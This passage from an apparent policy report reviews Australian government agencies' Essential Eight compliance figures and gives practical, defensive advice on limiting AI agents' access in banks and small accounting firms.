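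### How well do organisations carry out the basics?

Advice to build on existing security relies on that security being in place. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), which draws on survey answers from 94% of Australian government entities, reports that only 22% had reached Level Two or higher on all of the Essential Eight.

| Strategy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
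| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| All eight | 25% | 15% | 22% |

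The fall in 2024 mostly reflects the tougher standard that ASD set in November 2023, which requires logins that resist phishing, for instance.

The 22% figure is strict in one respect, because an entity's overall level is that of its weakest strategy. But the results for each strategy show that a minority of entities are doing most things properly, and many of the rest have several gaps. If success on each strategy had been independent of the others, fewer than 1% of entities would have passed all eight. In fact, about two-thirds of those that met the standard for logins also met it for the other seven.

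The 22% figure also includes both entities that must reach Level Two and entities that are only encouraged to, so it does not measure how many entities broke the rules. The entities reported their own results.

In another self-assessment, 92% of entities rated their overall compliance with the PSPF as effective in 2024–25, according to GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026). The two self-assessments use different methods, and the PSPF rating covers much more than computers, so the 22% figure is far more informative about whether an agency is ready to run an AI agent. iTnews reports that the Australian National Audit Office has also criticised agencies' patching and application hardening in past reviews.

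In 2025, 59% of entities told ASD that old technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, mostly because they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement. Old technology is a particular obstacle to zero trust for agents, because a system designed decades ago may accept only a permanent password. Someone then has to build and maintain a gateway in front of it.

Low compliance weakens the advice to secure AI within existing frameworks, but does not make it wrong. More than half of the entities have not reached Level Two for restricting administrative privileges. If one of them gives an agent the same access as the employee it works for, the agent may inherit rights that the employee should never have had. A separate AI security programme would not solve this, because the agent would still depend on the same accounts and servers.

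An agency with weak access controls can safely let a model summarise public reports on a computer that holds no credentials, but it should fix its accounts and logs before it connects an agent to its case files. Waiting for perfect compliance before using any AI would be excessive, and staff might well turn to unapproved tools in the meantime.

### Low-risk advice and actual use

ASD and its partners would limit AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but large financial firms are already using AI for more than that. APRA found many of them trialling or introducing it in loan processing, insurance claims, fraud prevention and software engineering. Loan applications contain salaries and debts, and a coding tool may be able to change the software that handles every customer's account.

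The letter is limited evidence because it describes AI in general and does not give the number of these systems that are agents. Some may only sort applications for a person to read. But the thefts from Drift's customers support the same conclusion, since the customer records those companies had connected to it can hardly count as non-sensitive data.

A bank that followed the joint guidance literally would have to give up many of the AI uses that interest it most. APRA instead warns that failing to embrace AI may be a strategic disadvantage, and asks for human involvement in high-risk decisions and a fallback for critical operations. APRA's approach is more realistic for a large bank with a security team and a regulator watching it. The agencies' advice is better for everyone else, since most organisations have neither.

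The two approaches can also apply to different steps of one job. A loan agent could check that an application is complete and draft a request for a missing payslip, while a member of staff decides whether to lend and the payment system refuses any instruction from the agent. The data would still be sensitive, so the bank would need to stop the agent from sending it to anyone but the applicant. The bank should not call the whole process low-risk because a person approves the loan at the end.

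### What a small organisation can do

A five-person accounting firm can't run a policy engine or test its own sandbox. Its security depends mainly on which product it buys, what it connects to that product and whether it leaves the protective settings on.

Defaults such as Replit's automatic separation of databases and Anthropic's check on its coding agent protect even small firms that have never heard of least privilege. A small firm should not switch off such defaults to save time.

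But a provider cannot know which of the firm's folders contain tax returns, or that one mailbox receives password resets for every client account. Some defaults also favour convenience, such as the permissions that build up under the Model Context Protocol. So the firm still has a few decisions to make:

- Give the assistant its own account where the product allows this, and connect it to one folder instead of the whole drive.
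- Choose read-only access, and leave banking and payroll disconnected.
- Turn off web access, memory and connections to other applications unless the job needs them.
- Require two-factor login for everyone who can use the assistant or change its settings.
- Keep a backup that the assistant's account cannot reach.
- Write down each connection and how to cancel it.

The last item takes perhaps half an hour and would have saved some of Drift's customers a search during an emergency. The firm should repeat the check after major updates, since a provider may add features the firm didn't ask for.

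A firm with five staff can also ask its own provider some of CISA's questions for industrial suppliers. These include whether the provider trains models on customers' data, where it stores that data, and whether the customer can disable the AI features. The firm has little power to negotiate different terms, but it can choose another product if it dislikes the answers.

Even with these steps, it is not safe for the assistant to read clients' emails, search their tax records and send messages unattended, because that combination is still the lethal trifecta. The firm can instead have the assistant draft replies and an accountant send them after checking the recipient and any attachments. This is manageable at a few dozen emails a day.
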